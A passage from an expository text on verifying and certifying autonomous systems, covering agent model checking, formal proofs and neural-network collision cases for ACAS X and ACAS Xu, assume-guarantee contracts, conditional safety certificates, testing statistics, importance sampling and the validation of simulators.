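The Ames group translated the Lisp by hand and did not prove that their simplified model preserved every error. A later approach checks the decision-making program itself, which is feasible because the program is kept small. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) divide a system into an agent, which makes the high-level choices, and the controllers that carry them out. On an unmanned aircraft, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent acts again only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is needed.

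Separating the agent from the controllers reduces the number of cases that verification must cover. A controller deals with continuous quantities such as speed, whereas the agent usually receives yes-or-no facts, such as whether the speed has passed a threshold. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that the traditional approach of modelling the decisions and the motion together scales poorly as the decisions become more complex. Engineers can analyse the controllers separately and combine the results.

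The agent's program consists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is just an entry in the program's memory, such as "obstacle ahead", and an intention is a goal that the program is currently pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to verify that the agent never chooses something that it believes will turn out badly:

B(φ → ◊bad) → ¬I(φ)

B means "the agent believes", ◊ means "at some future time" and I means "the agent intends". So if the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. The model checker runs the agent's program with every combination of incoming facts, so nobody has to predict which combinations will occur in the real world. It examines the agent's beliefs and intentions along every path.

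In one example, a robot searches a collapsed building. The checker confirms that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. In another, a satellite must return to its path after a fuel leak pushes it away. Attempts to prove this failed and exposed several bugs. For example, if a request to move elsewhere arrived during the correction, the satellite could try to reach two places at once.

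The third example covers an unmanned aircraft and a few of the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air. If the agent believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on, it must turn right. If it is making a navigational turn near an aerodrome and has no instructions to the contrary, it must not turn right. The checker verified that the agent obeys formal versions of these rules. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add that such work can reveal inconsistencies in the rules themselves. For instance, these two rules, taken literally, conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on during a navigational turn near an aerodrome, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

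A proof of this kind shows how the agent acts on its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. Suppose the delivery vehicle's agent provably brakes whenever it believes that a person is in its path. If dirt on the camera window hides a child and the radar also fails to detect the child, the agent does not form that belief and drives on toward the child, even though the proof is correct. An agent that never believed anything was dangerous would satisfy the formula above without ever avoiding a danger.

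Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit and defend the approach in two ways. First, nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what every action will do. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, likewise conclude that developers cannot feasibly check every interaction between a system and the world, and must work with simplified models, extensive tests or monitoring in service. Second, people judge one another in a similar way. A pilot who considers all the available information and competently chooses the safest option has behaved safely, even if the information was wrong. Certifiers can also examine an agent's intentions, whereas they normally just assume that a pilot's are good.

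The second defence is good for assigning blame but weaker for certification. A regulator asks how often the vehicle will hit someone, and that depends at least as much on whether the vehicle's beliefs are true as on how it acts on them. Checking the agent does not show that the perception program is reliable, so that assumption needs separate evidence.

### Proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

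Proofs can include motion when a few equations describe it well. The best-known examples concern ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the one on today's airliners. The version for airliners gives the pilot vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses them using a large table of scores, which its designers computed by optimising over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

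*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) works out the conditions under which an instruction is safe, proves them correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera, and compares the system's table with those conditions. This method was used because checking every situation in the table directly was infeasible.

A simple case shows what such a condition looks like. Two aircraft approach head-on at the same height and in level flight, and one receives the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or v = 25 ft/s. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so a = 8.04 ft/s². During the acceleration the aircraft climbs v²/2a, about 39 feet, and after that it climbs at a steady 25 ft/s. If the pilot responds immediately, it is 100 feet higher after

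t = (100 + v²/2a) / v ≈ 5.6 seconds.

The aircraft must gain this height before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. If the two aircraft close at 800 ft/s, the instruction is safe at distances above roughly 500 + 800 × 5.6 = 4,980 feet. The proved conditions cover all heights, speeds and instructions in this way, and a further version allows for pilots who take up to five seconds to react.

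The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumptions about the other aircraft. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proves that from certain starting conditions one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other does. This still requires a limit on the other aircraft's manoeuvres, because an aircraft can't reliably escape a more agile one.

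The comparison with the table covered 648 billion states and took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers, according to the group's longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's instruction failed the proved condition but another instruction would have passed. The first condition, which required an instruction to be safe even if no other followed it, produced about 15 billion counterexamples. ACAS X could resolve many of these by changing its instruction later. A second condition allowed for one such change and left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

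Not all of these states are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. But the comparison also uncovered unexpected behaviour in the table, which the researchers reported to the developers. They call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it did not cover the values that ACAS X interpolates between the stored states.

The proofs took a lot of work. Jeannin and colleagues used two equivalent versions of each condition, one convenient for proofs and one that a computer could evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents a method for replacing one version with the other inside an existing proof. It cut an ACAS X proof from over 200 prover instructions to 16. This makes the proof much easier to maintain, but the theorem still rests on the same assumptions about the aircraft.

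#### Networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, issues instructions to turn left or right. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need about 3 megabytes. Each has six layers of 50 units. These networks became a standard test case for verification tools.

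Most of that work checked single decisions, for example that a network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such open-loop properties do not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how they respond and on what the networks command next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also says that a safety guarantee has to include the motion of the aircraft. Closed-loop properties cover the networks and the aircraft together.

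Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the whole range of speeds and directions. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. The method works backwards:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the networks, so that the networks receive only finitely many different inputs.
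2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each set and each possible command, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Run the networks on those positions and keep the ones for which they really issue that command.
4. Repeat. If no earlier positions remain, the collision cannot happen. If the path leads back beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it can.

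The method usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the collisions without rounding, using the original networks, which also failed. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but the networks received them as very different numbers.

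Random simulation was much less effective at finding collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at different heights and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches contained none.

Bak and Tran proved that the networks avoid collisions when aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. These speeds start at about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than airliners cruise. At 964 ft/s, the original networks could still cause a collision. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, but a developer could deploy that version, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier. The collisions show that networks can pass many open-loop checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision. They do not show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks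 were an early prototype.

These networks have 300 units each, whereas vehicles and robots increasingly use large models that process images and language. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report severe scaling problems when researchers apply formal verification directly to such models, and they consider complete verification of realistic systems containing them not yet feasible. Recent work extends to networks that label every part of an image, but it guarantees only a limit on the probability of error, under stated assumptions about the inputs.

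### Perception without a specification

Every proof above needed a requirement that someone could write as a formula, and this is a more basic limitation that faster tools would not remove. "Within 500 feet" is easy to write as a formula because it concerns distances. But nobody has a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian, and if one existed, the vehicle could use it instead of a network. Developers can specify substitutes, such as requiring that small changes to the pixels never change the network's output, but a network that labels every image "empty road" would also meet that requirement.

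Zheng and colleagues move the specification from the pixels to the output of the perception program. The program should report objects, positions and times in an explicit form, along with its uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable. Engineers can then prove that the planner is safe if, say, every reported distance is correct to within two metres, and use test data to estimate how often that holds. The two-metre bound is a statistical finding and applies only to conditions like those in the test data. Engineers also need to check the translation from pixels to objects. If the perception program measures positions from the front bumper and the planner treats them as measured from the rear axle, every report will have the right format but be wrong by the same few metres.

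Language models can help with the work of formal verification. Zheng and colleagues propose that a model draft specifications, programs and proofs, and that an independent checker accept or reject each one. An error by the model then wastes time but does not compromise safety, as long as the checker is sound and the specification is right. The specification is the weak point, because the checker cannot check whether a formula expresses what the engineers meant. If they forget to require that a vehicle stop for a person lying in the road, software that fails to stop can still be proved to meet its specification.

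The remaining option is to leave the network unverified and have a monitor hand control to a verified fallback when the conditions for trusting the network no longer hold. For the delivery vehicle, this replaces a proof about millions of learned parameters with a proof about steering to the kerb and stopping. But the monitor also depends on sensors, so if neither the camera nor the radar detects the child, the child will not trigger the fallback.

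## Contracts between components

The delivery vehicle's planner can stop it in time only if the perception program reports obstacles early enough, which requires the sensors to have a clear view. Often a different company builds each part. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, describe how carmakers and aircraft builders came to buy whole subsystems from suppliers. Mistakes then surfaced late, when somebody first put the parts together.

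Engineers can write a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The component can be a brake, a neural network or a language-model agent, and its surroundings include the other components and the physical environment, such as the street. Engineers can check whether the contracts fit together before building the components, and can later use them to find out which component caused a failure.

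### What a contract states

A contract C = (A, G) consists of two sets of runs, or possible histories of the system. The assumption A contains the runs on which the surroundings behave as the component needs. The guarantee G contains the runs on which the component does its job. If M is the set of runs that a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In other words, the component does its job whenever the surroundings behave as assumed. If they don't, it may do anything.

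For the perception program, the assumption might be "no heavy rain", and the guarantee might be "the program reports every obstacle in the vehicle's path at a distance of at least D". The planner and brakes determine D. At 15 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If 0.4 seconds pass between the report and the start of braking, it travels another 6 m, so the perception program must guarantee D = 28.5 m.

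Now suppose heavy rain cuts the detection range to 25 m. No component is faulty, but the perception program's assumption has failed and the vehicle may hit something. A lower speed restores the contract. The highest safe speed v satisfies

v²/10 + 0.4v = 25

which gives v = −2 + √254, or about 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). But this answer still assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If wet asphalt reduces that to 4 m/s², the limit drops to about 12.6 m/s, so the same rain can break two assumptions at once.

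### Replacing and combining components

The algebra is simplest when the guarantee G also includes every run on which the assumption fails. Engineers call such a contract saturated. Saturating a contract does not change which components satisfy it, but it ensures that every run of those components lies in G.

A saturated contract (A, G) refines another, (A′, G′), if A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′. It assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any component that satisfies it can replace one built to the other contract. A contract that requires a perception program to report obstacles at 32 m in the same weather refines the contract above. A contract that requires 40 m but only in daylight does not, because it assumes more.

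Connecting two components with saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) produces a system with this contract, where ¬ means "all runs outside":

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The guarantee is that both components meet their own guarantees. A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would be too strong an assumption. The planner assumes that reports arrive at 28.5 m or more, and A₁ ∩ A₂ would require the street to ensure this, although the perception program is responsible for it. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) removes that requirement by adding the runs on which at least one component breaks its guarantee. Two correct components never produce such a run, so the surroundings don't have to rule it out.

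Three runs show the effect:

| Run | In A₁ ∩ A₂ | In G₁ ∩ G₂ | In A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, report at 30 m, vehicle stops | yes | yes | yes |
| Dry, report at 20 m | no | no | yes |
| Heavy rain, report at 20 m | no | yes | no |

In the dry run with a late report, the perception program has broken its guarantee, so the combined contract places no requirement on the street. In the rainy run, both assumptions fail, so both saturated guarantees count as met. That run lies outside A, so the system still assumes no heavy rain. Without saturation, the late report in the rain would count as a broken guarantee, and the formula would wrongly imply that the vehicle is safe in heavy rain.

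Combining contracts can also reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti, a program that calculates with contracts, to requirements that involve time. In the paper's emergency-braking example, a supervisor program commands a speed, and the vehicle requires commands of at least 2 m/s while it is moving. When an obstacle is 15 to 20 m away, no warning is active, and the supervisor may command less than 2 m/s. Pacti detected the mismatch and added an assumption: if no warning is active, the nearest obstacle is at least 20 m away. Together with the warning rules, this means that no obstacle is ever 15 to 20 m away. Engineers can't guarantee that on a real street, so they would have to change one of the contracts.

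Pacti can also compute the contract that a missing component must satisfy, given a goal and the contracts of the existing components. The 28.5 m requirement above came from this kind of calculation. In the braking example, both calculations together took about a second.

### Adding probabilities

The contracts so far hold on every run, which nobody can usually prove for a neural network. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that computes a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds, along with a confidence in that bound. At 99.9% confidence, the method may produce a bound that is too high at most once in a thousand uses. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

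- **Tests.** The tool draws random scenes from a description of the traffic, simulates them and calculates a bound from the number of passes.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify. If Lean accepts it, the probability is 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user enters a probability and a confidence, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

If two connected components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the system satisfies the combined contract with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound doesn't require their failures to be independent, because it covers the worst case, in which the two components never fail on the same run.

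The main case study is a simulated car that must keep more than 5 m behind the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 10 cm if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is also within 10 cm of the true distance, because it lies between the two accurate readings or equals one of them. A proof therefore covers these conditions, which make up about 35% of the scenes, and the tool can run all its tests on the other 65%.

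Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the perception system in all conditions. Each analysis had eight hours:

| | All conditions tested | Proof plus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519, of which the proof covers 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Observed pass rate of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

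The bounds for the whole car are one percentage point lower than those for perception because Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes meet their contract with only 99% probability. They proved that the program that triggers full braking meets its contract. The overall confidence is 99.8%. Fifteen minutes of testing with the proof gave a stronger result than eight hours without it.

This gain may be smaller than it looks. Only about half a percentage point comes from a smaller statistical margin, and the rest comes from the higher pass rate. But both analyses estimate how often the same perception system is accurate in the same simulated traffic, so their pass rates should be similar. They differ by 2.5 points, which is too much to be chance, possibly because the simulated sensors sometimes break their manufacturers' guarantees. Testing in all conditions would count those failures, whereas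 the proof assumes that they never happen.

A second case study, in which a drone flies along a wall in the wind, does not have this problem, because neither analysis recorded a failure. After eight hours, 1,752 simulated flights in all conditions gave a bound of 99.61%. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 flights in difficult conditions and counted another 1,980 as passes because the proof covered them, which gave 99.81%. The proof halved the failure rate that the evidence could not rule out. The proofs for the car took a long time to write by hand, but the AI agent Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so using an AI to write them does not weaken the result.

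Both case studies are simplified, and a car that may come too close in 5% of scenes is far from certifiable. The bounds also apply only to the simulation, so the 99.8% confidence does not account for any flaws in it.

### Certificates with conditions

The delivery vehicle's developers could deal with rain by limiting the speed to 13.9 m/s at all times, even on dry days. Alternatively, they could have the vehicle monitor its detection range and slow down only when necessary, but the monitor must then be reliable enough for people's safety to depend on it.

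Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, extend this kind of monitoring to groups of machines from different manufacturers. According to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), safety experts or an authorised body issue a ConSert after checking the safety argument by hand, as they would for an ordinary certificate. But a ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions, which the machines check while they operate.

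Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) give an example with two trucks in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*. A person drives the leading truck, and a computer keeps the following truck close behind it to reduce air drag and save fuel. The safe gap is the distance the follower needs to react and stop, minus the distance the leader needs to stop. The follower therefore needs the leader's speed, which the leader sends by radio.

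For the shortest gap, the follower's ConSert requires three things:

- The radio delay is under 300 milliseconds.
- The follower's own speed measurement is working.
- The leader guarantees that it overstates its speed by at most 2 km/h.

The leader can give this guarantee while it has two working speed measurements, one from the wheels and one calculated from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader can guarantee only that the error is at most 4 km/h, and the follower has to keep a longer gap. If the leader can give neither guarantee, the trucks stop driving as a platoon. At 80 km/h, if the leader can brake at 9.81 m/s², an error of 2 km/h makes its stopping distance look about 1.2 m too long, and an error of 4 km/h about 2.5 m. The follower must add at least this much to the gap.

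Each manufacturer can have its truck certified without knowing which truck it will meet. On the road, the trucks' computers only match guarantees with requirements, using yes-or-no logic, and can make only agreements that the certifiers approved in advance. Reich and colleagues present a design and report no road trial. Their work shows that two manufacturers could write such an agreement down, but not how often a truck would wrongly classify its own sensors as healthy.

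### Re-certifying after a change

Developers update software often, and repeating every test after each update would be very expensive. Incremental certification means updating the safety case only where a change affects it, and contracts help identify those places. If the new component satisfies a contract that refines the old component's contract, the argument for the rest of the system still holds.

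Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, apply this to an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must receive a command within 10 ms of the pilot pressing the pedal. The contract assumes delays of at most 4 ms in the control unit, 4 ms in the hydraulics, 0.1 ms in communication and 1 ms in the emergency mode, 9.1 ms in all. It also specifies the processor and the compiler. If a supplier delivers a new control unit that takes 3 ms under the same assumptions, the brake system's contract still holds. If the manufacturer changes the processor, the existing evidence no longer supports the control unit's contract or the system's. Each contract lists its evidence, so the engineers can see that they need to repeat both timing analyses.

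A contract with fewer assumptions is affected by fewer changes, so Sljivo and colleagues add a simple timer that starts when the pilot presses the pedal. If no braking command has arrived after 9 ms, the timer activates the emergency brake within another 1 ms. The 10 ms limit holds even if a new processor slows the normal controls, provided the timer and the emergency brake are independent of those controls.

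The saving is smaller for learned components. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the delivery vehicle's developers would have to repeat all the perception tests after each update. They could keep the evidence for the brakes and the planner, as long as the new network still meets its contract.

### Where contracts fall short

Sljivo and colleagues regard all contracts as incomplete, because nobody can write down every assumption. They suggest comparing each contract with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes. The comparison reveals a missing assumption only if the fault tree includes it. Their example of a missed assumption is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from its predecessor. The software was needed only before lift-off, but the engineers left it running because a restart might have taken too long. During the flight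 it caused an arithmetic error that made the processor restart. Something similar could happen to the delivery vehicle if a new perception program meets its own contract but uses more of a shared processor. The planner would then react more slowly, and the 0.4 second delay in the stopping calculation would no longer be right.

A contract can also fail when the meaning of a message changes. Suppose the perception program gives each possible obstacle a confidence score, and the planner ignores scores below 0.3. After retraining, the network gives lower scores to everything, and a pedestrian who used to score 0.4 now scores 0.25, so the planner ignores the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues want contracts to cover how well confidence scores match actual accuracy, and want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. Developers would still have to recheck what the scores mean after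 each retraining.

The rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 is safe when the system needs every component, but its guarantee weakens as components are added. With 100 components that each meet their contracts with a probability of 99.9%, it guarantees only 90% for the system. Redundant components are harder to analyse because their failures may coincide, as those of the student-written programs did. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, the two contracts guarantee only that both miss the same pedestrian at most one time in a thousand. The figure would be one in a million if their failures were independent.

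Benveniste and colleagues' own example has this weakness. In it, a monitoring unit is meant to shut the system down if the control unit fails. When they combine the contracts for normal operation and for failures, the resulting contract assumes that the two units never fail together. The algebra makes this assumption visible, but only evidence about the hardware can show whether it is true.

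## Virtual certification and the statistics of testing

Developers have to test a component when nobody can prove that it keeps its contract. Much of this testing takes place in simulation, where a collision harms no one. Virtual certification uses these results as formal evidence for approving a system. *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods*, an annex to older vehicle approval rules, already provides for calculations on a mathematical model of a vehicle's structure. A driverless vehicle is harder to simulate because the model must also include the street and everyone on it. Even so, *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) argues that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system.

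### From the street to the test run

The developer first defines the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the vehicle needs approval. For the delivery vehicle, this might be the streets of one town, by day, at up to 15 m/s, in dry weather or light rain.

The second step is to derive scenarios. A scenario is a short traffic sequence with some values left open. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the open values are the pedestrian's speed and distance, the width of the van, the light, the grip of the road and the gap to the car behind. Engineers take scenarios from recorded traffic and from their analysis of what could go wrong, and generate others at random. The United Nations rules of June 2026 require a documented method that covers normal driving, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's equipment,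 according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose.

Third, the developer runs the system through the scenarios. At first only the driving software runs, on ordinary computers. Later the simulator feeds signals to the vehicle's real electronics, or to a complete vehicle on a test bed. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded traffic that does not react to it. In a closed-loop test, the simulated road users respond to what the vehicle does. If a new version of the planner brakes earlier than the old one, the car behind in a replayed recording would drive straight through the vehicle, since the recorded driver had no reason to slow down.

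The fourth step is to measure coverage, meaning how much of the operational design domain the tests have reached. If each of the six open values above can take five settings, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Because 25 well-chosen runs can include every possible pair of settings, a developer could report 100% coverage of pairs after running only those. But the same runs include only a fifth of the possible combinations of three settings, so they would probably miss a collision that needs dim light, a wet road and a fast pedestrian. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and it is not a probability of failure.

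The developer must show that the simulator is credible for each claim it is used to support. A simulator that reproduces braking well may still be useless for testing whether the camera recognises a child in low sun.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on an unknown fraction p of trials. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

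(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1%. The same formula works for hours of operation, so a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7. If engineers then repair the software, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

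Less ambitious targets also require a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

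Simulation can supply many hours of testing. Ten thousand computers, each running at ten times real speed, would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and contain the same mix of situations as real service. A thousand slight variations on one street corner can't be counted as a thousand independent trials.

The simulator's errors also limit what virtual testing can show. Let ε be the rate at which the real vehicle would fail in situations that the simulated vehicle handles safely. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus ε. To bound ε, engineers have to repeat simulated runs with a physical vehicle, and the 3/n rule applies to those runs as well. If 300 randomly chosen runs that were safe in simulation are also safe on the road, ε could still be as high as 1% of runs, even after three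 billion simulated hours.

### How far prior evidence helps

Butler and Finelli's argument about redundant programs also rests on this arithmetic. They concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, with or without redundant versions. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined whether a certifier could make up the shortfall with other evidence, such as good engineering practice or experience with similar products.

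Their calculation treats the certifier's confidence as a probability that test results update. In a simple version, the certifier initially gives the system an even chance of running for b hours without a failure. After t hours of failure-free testing, the chance that it survives another s hours is

(b + t) / (b + t + s)

A certifier with no prior evidence has b = 0, so t clean hours give only an even chance of another t clean hours. If the certifier wants an even chance of a billion clean hours and the developer can run only 10,000 hours of tests, b must be 999,990,000 hours. The certifier must have believed almost the whole claim before the tests began, since the tests contribute only one part in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that anyone can justify, but not by enough, and concluded that no method then available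 could validate such extreme claims for complex software.

Prior evidence is more useful when the claim is modest and the component is simple. Suppose the delivery vehicle's fallback must fail on no more than one in 10,000 emergency stops. The 3/n rule requires 30,000 clean trials for 95% confidence. If a formal proof has already made the certifier 90% sure that the fallback never fails, about 7,500 are enough, even if the certifier assigns the remaining 10% to a failure rate just above the limit, where a violation is hardest to detect by testing. The reduction depends entirely on that 90% prior belief, and 7,500 clean trials would not reveal that the belief was unjustified. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a large perception network never fails.

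### Sampling rare events on purpose

Most simulated hours are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation than in reality, then correcting the result for the difference. If a situation x has probability f(x) on the street and q(x) in the simulation, a failure in that situation gets the weight f(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

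Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 passes of a parked van, and that the delivery vehicle hits 1% of those who do. The true rate is therefore one collision per million passes, although the developer doesn't know this. In ordinary simulation, the developer would need about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions. With importance sampling, the pedestrian steps out in half the runs:

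- Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 include a pedestrian who steps out, and about 50 of these end in a collision.
- Each collision has the weight 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
- The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 in a million. The developer has reached it with a five-thousandth of the runs, but the result's accuracy depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which has to come from observing real streets. If pedestrians step out twice as often as that, the true collision rate is twice as high.

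Importance sampling works well for dangers that the developer knows how to make more frequent, but it can miss others. Suppose the vehicle has a second fault: once in a million passes, when the pedestrian stays on the pavement, it mistakes the gap beside the van for a lane and mounts the kerb. The true rate is now two in a million. The simulation contains only about 5,000 runs in which the pedestrian stays put, so there is a 99.5% chance that this fault never appears and the developer reports half the true rate with a narrow interval. If the fault does appear, that one failure, with a weight of about 2, makes the estimate about 200 times larger.

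In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of what to make more frequent by training the surrounding simulated traffic to behave dangerously at the moments that matter most. They then tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks, where it reacted to both simulated cars and its real surroundings. The evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. That would cut three billion hours to between 30,000 and three million, provided the model of ordinary traffic used for the weights is right.

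### How closely simulated and physical runs agree

Virtual certification needs comparisons between simulated and real tests, such as the one Fremont, Kim and colleagues made in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated a car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, in encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

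This result is good for a developer looking for faults, because the simulator found dangerous cases far more efficiently than random track tests could. The second figure matters more to a certifier, since about one in fifteen of the cases that passed in simulation went wrong in reality. The team chose the cases because they were interesting, so this is not a failure rate for everyday driving, but the gap between simulation and reality is enormous compared with a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

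In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical vehicle with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the same vehicle and track. Even with a faithful copy, they found shortcomings serious enough to threaten test methods that use only virtual cars. The results of some kinds of test carried over to the physical vehicle. For others, the driving network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what would happen in reality. A developer could use such findings to decide which physical tests to skip, though driving a model car on a small track is very different from driving on a town street.

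Newer simulators are neural networks that learn from video to predict what the cameras will see after each action, rather than calculating light and motion from equations written by engineers. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, adapted a video-generating model to test eight versions of the software for a two-armed robot, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials on five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, both in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. It also predicted which kinds of change would hurt performance most, and it exposed unsafe behaviour.

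Those conclusions about relative performance help a developer choose between two versions, but a certifier needs to know how often the chosen version will fail. A simulator can rank versions correctly even if every failure rate it estimates is wrong. Learned simulators also bring back the problem of shared mistakes. If the video model and the robot's software were trained on similar recordings, both may make errors on the same unusual object, and the simulated run will then show no problem.

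### What regulators require of a simulator

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under its original text of August 2022, simulation counts as evidence, but an approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests wherever they fit the operational design domain. These tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the car in front swerves away.

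The manufacturer must describe its simulation tools in a "simulation handbook" and maintain the handbook for as long as it uses the tools. It must store every version of the tools that produced certification data and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. Simulations with random elements must be exactly repeatable. The manufacturer must also justify its confidence in the people who validate and use the tools. The more technical requirements fall into three groups.

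Verification means checking that the simulator correctly implements its equations. The manufacturer estimates rounding and other numerical errors, searches for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, and finds which inputs affect the result most. If the delivery vehicle's braking is 10% weaker than in the simulation, its stopping distance rises from 22.5 m to 25 m. If its speed is instead 10% higher, the distance rises to 27.2 m, so the speed error adds about twice as much distance as the braking error.

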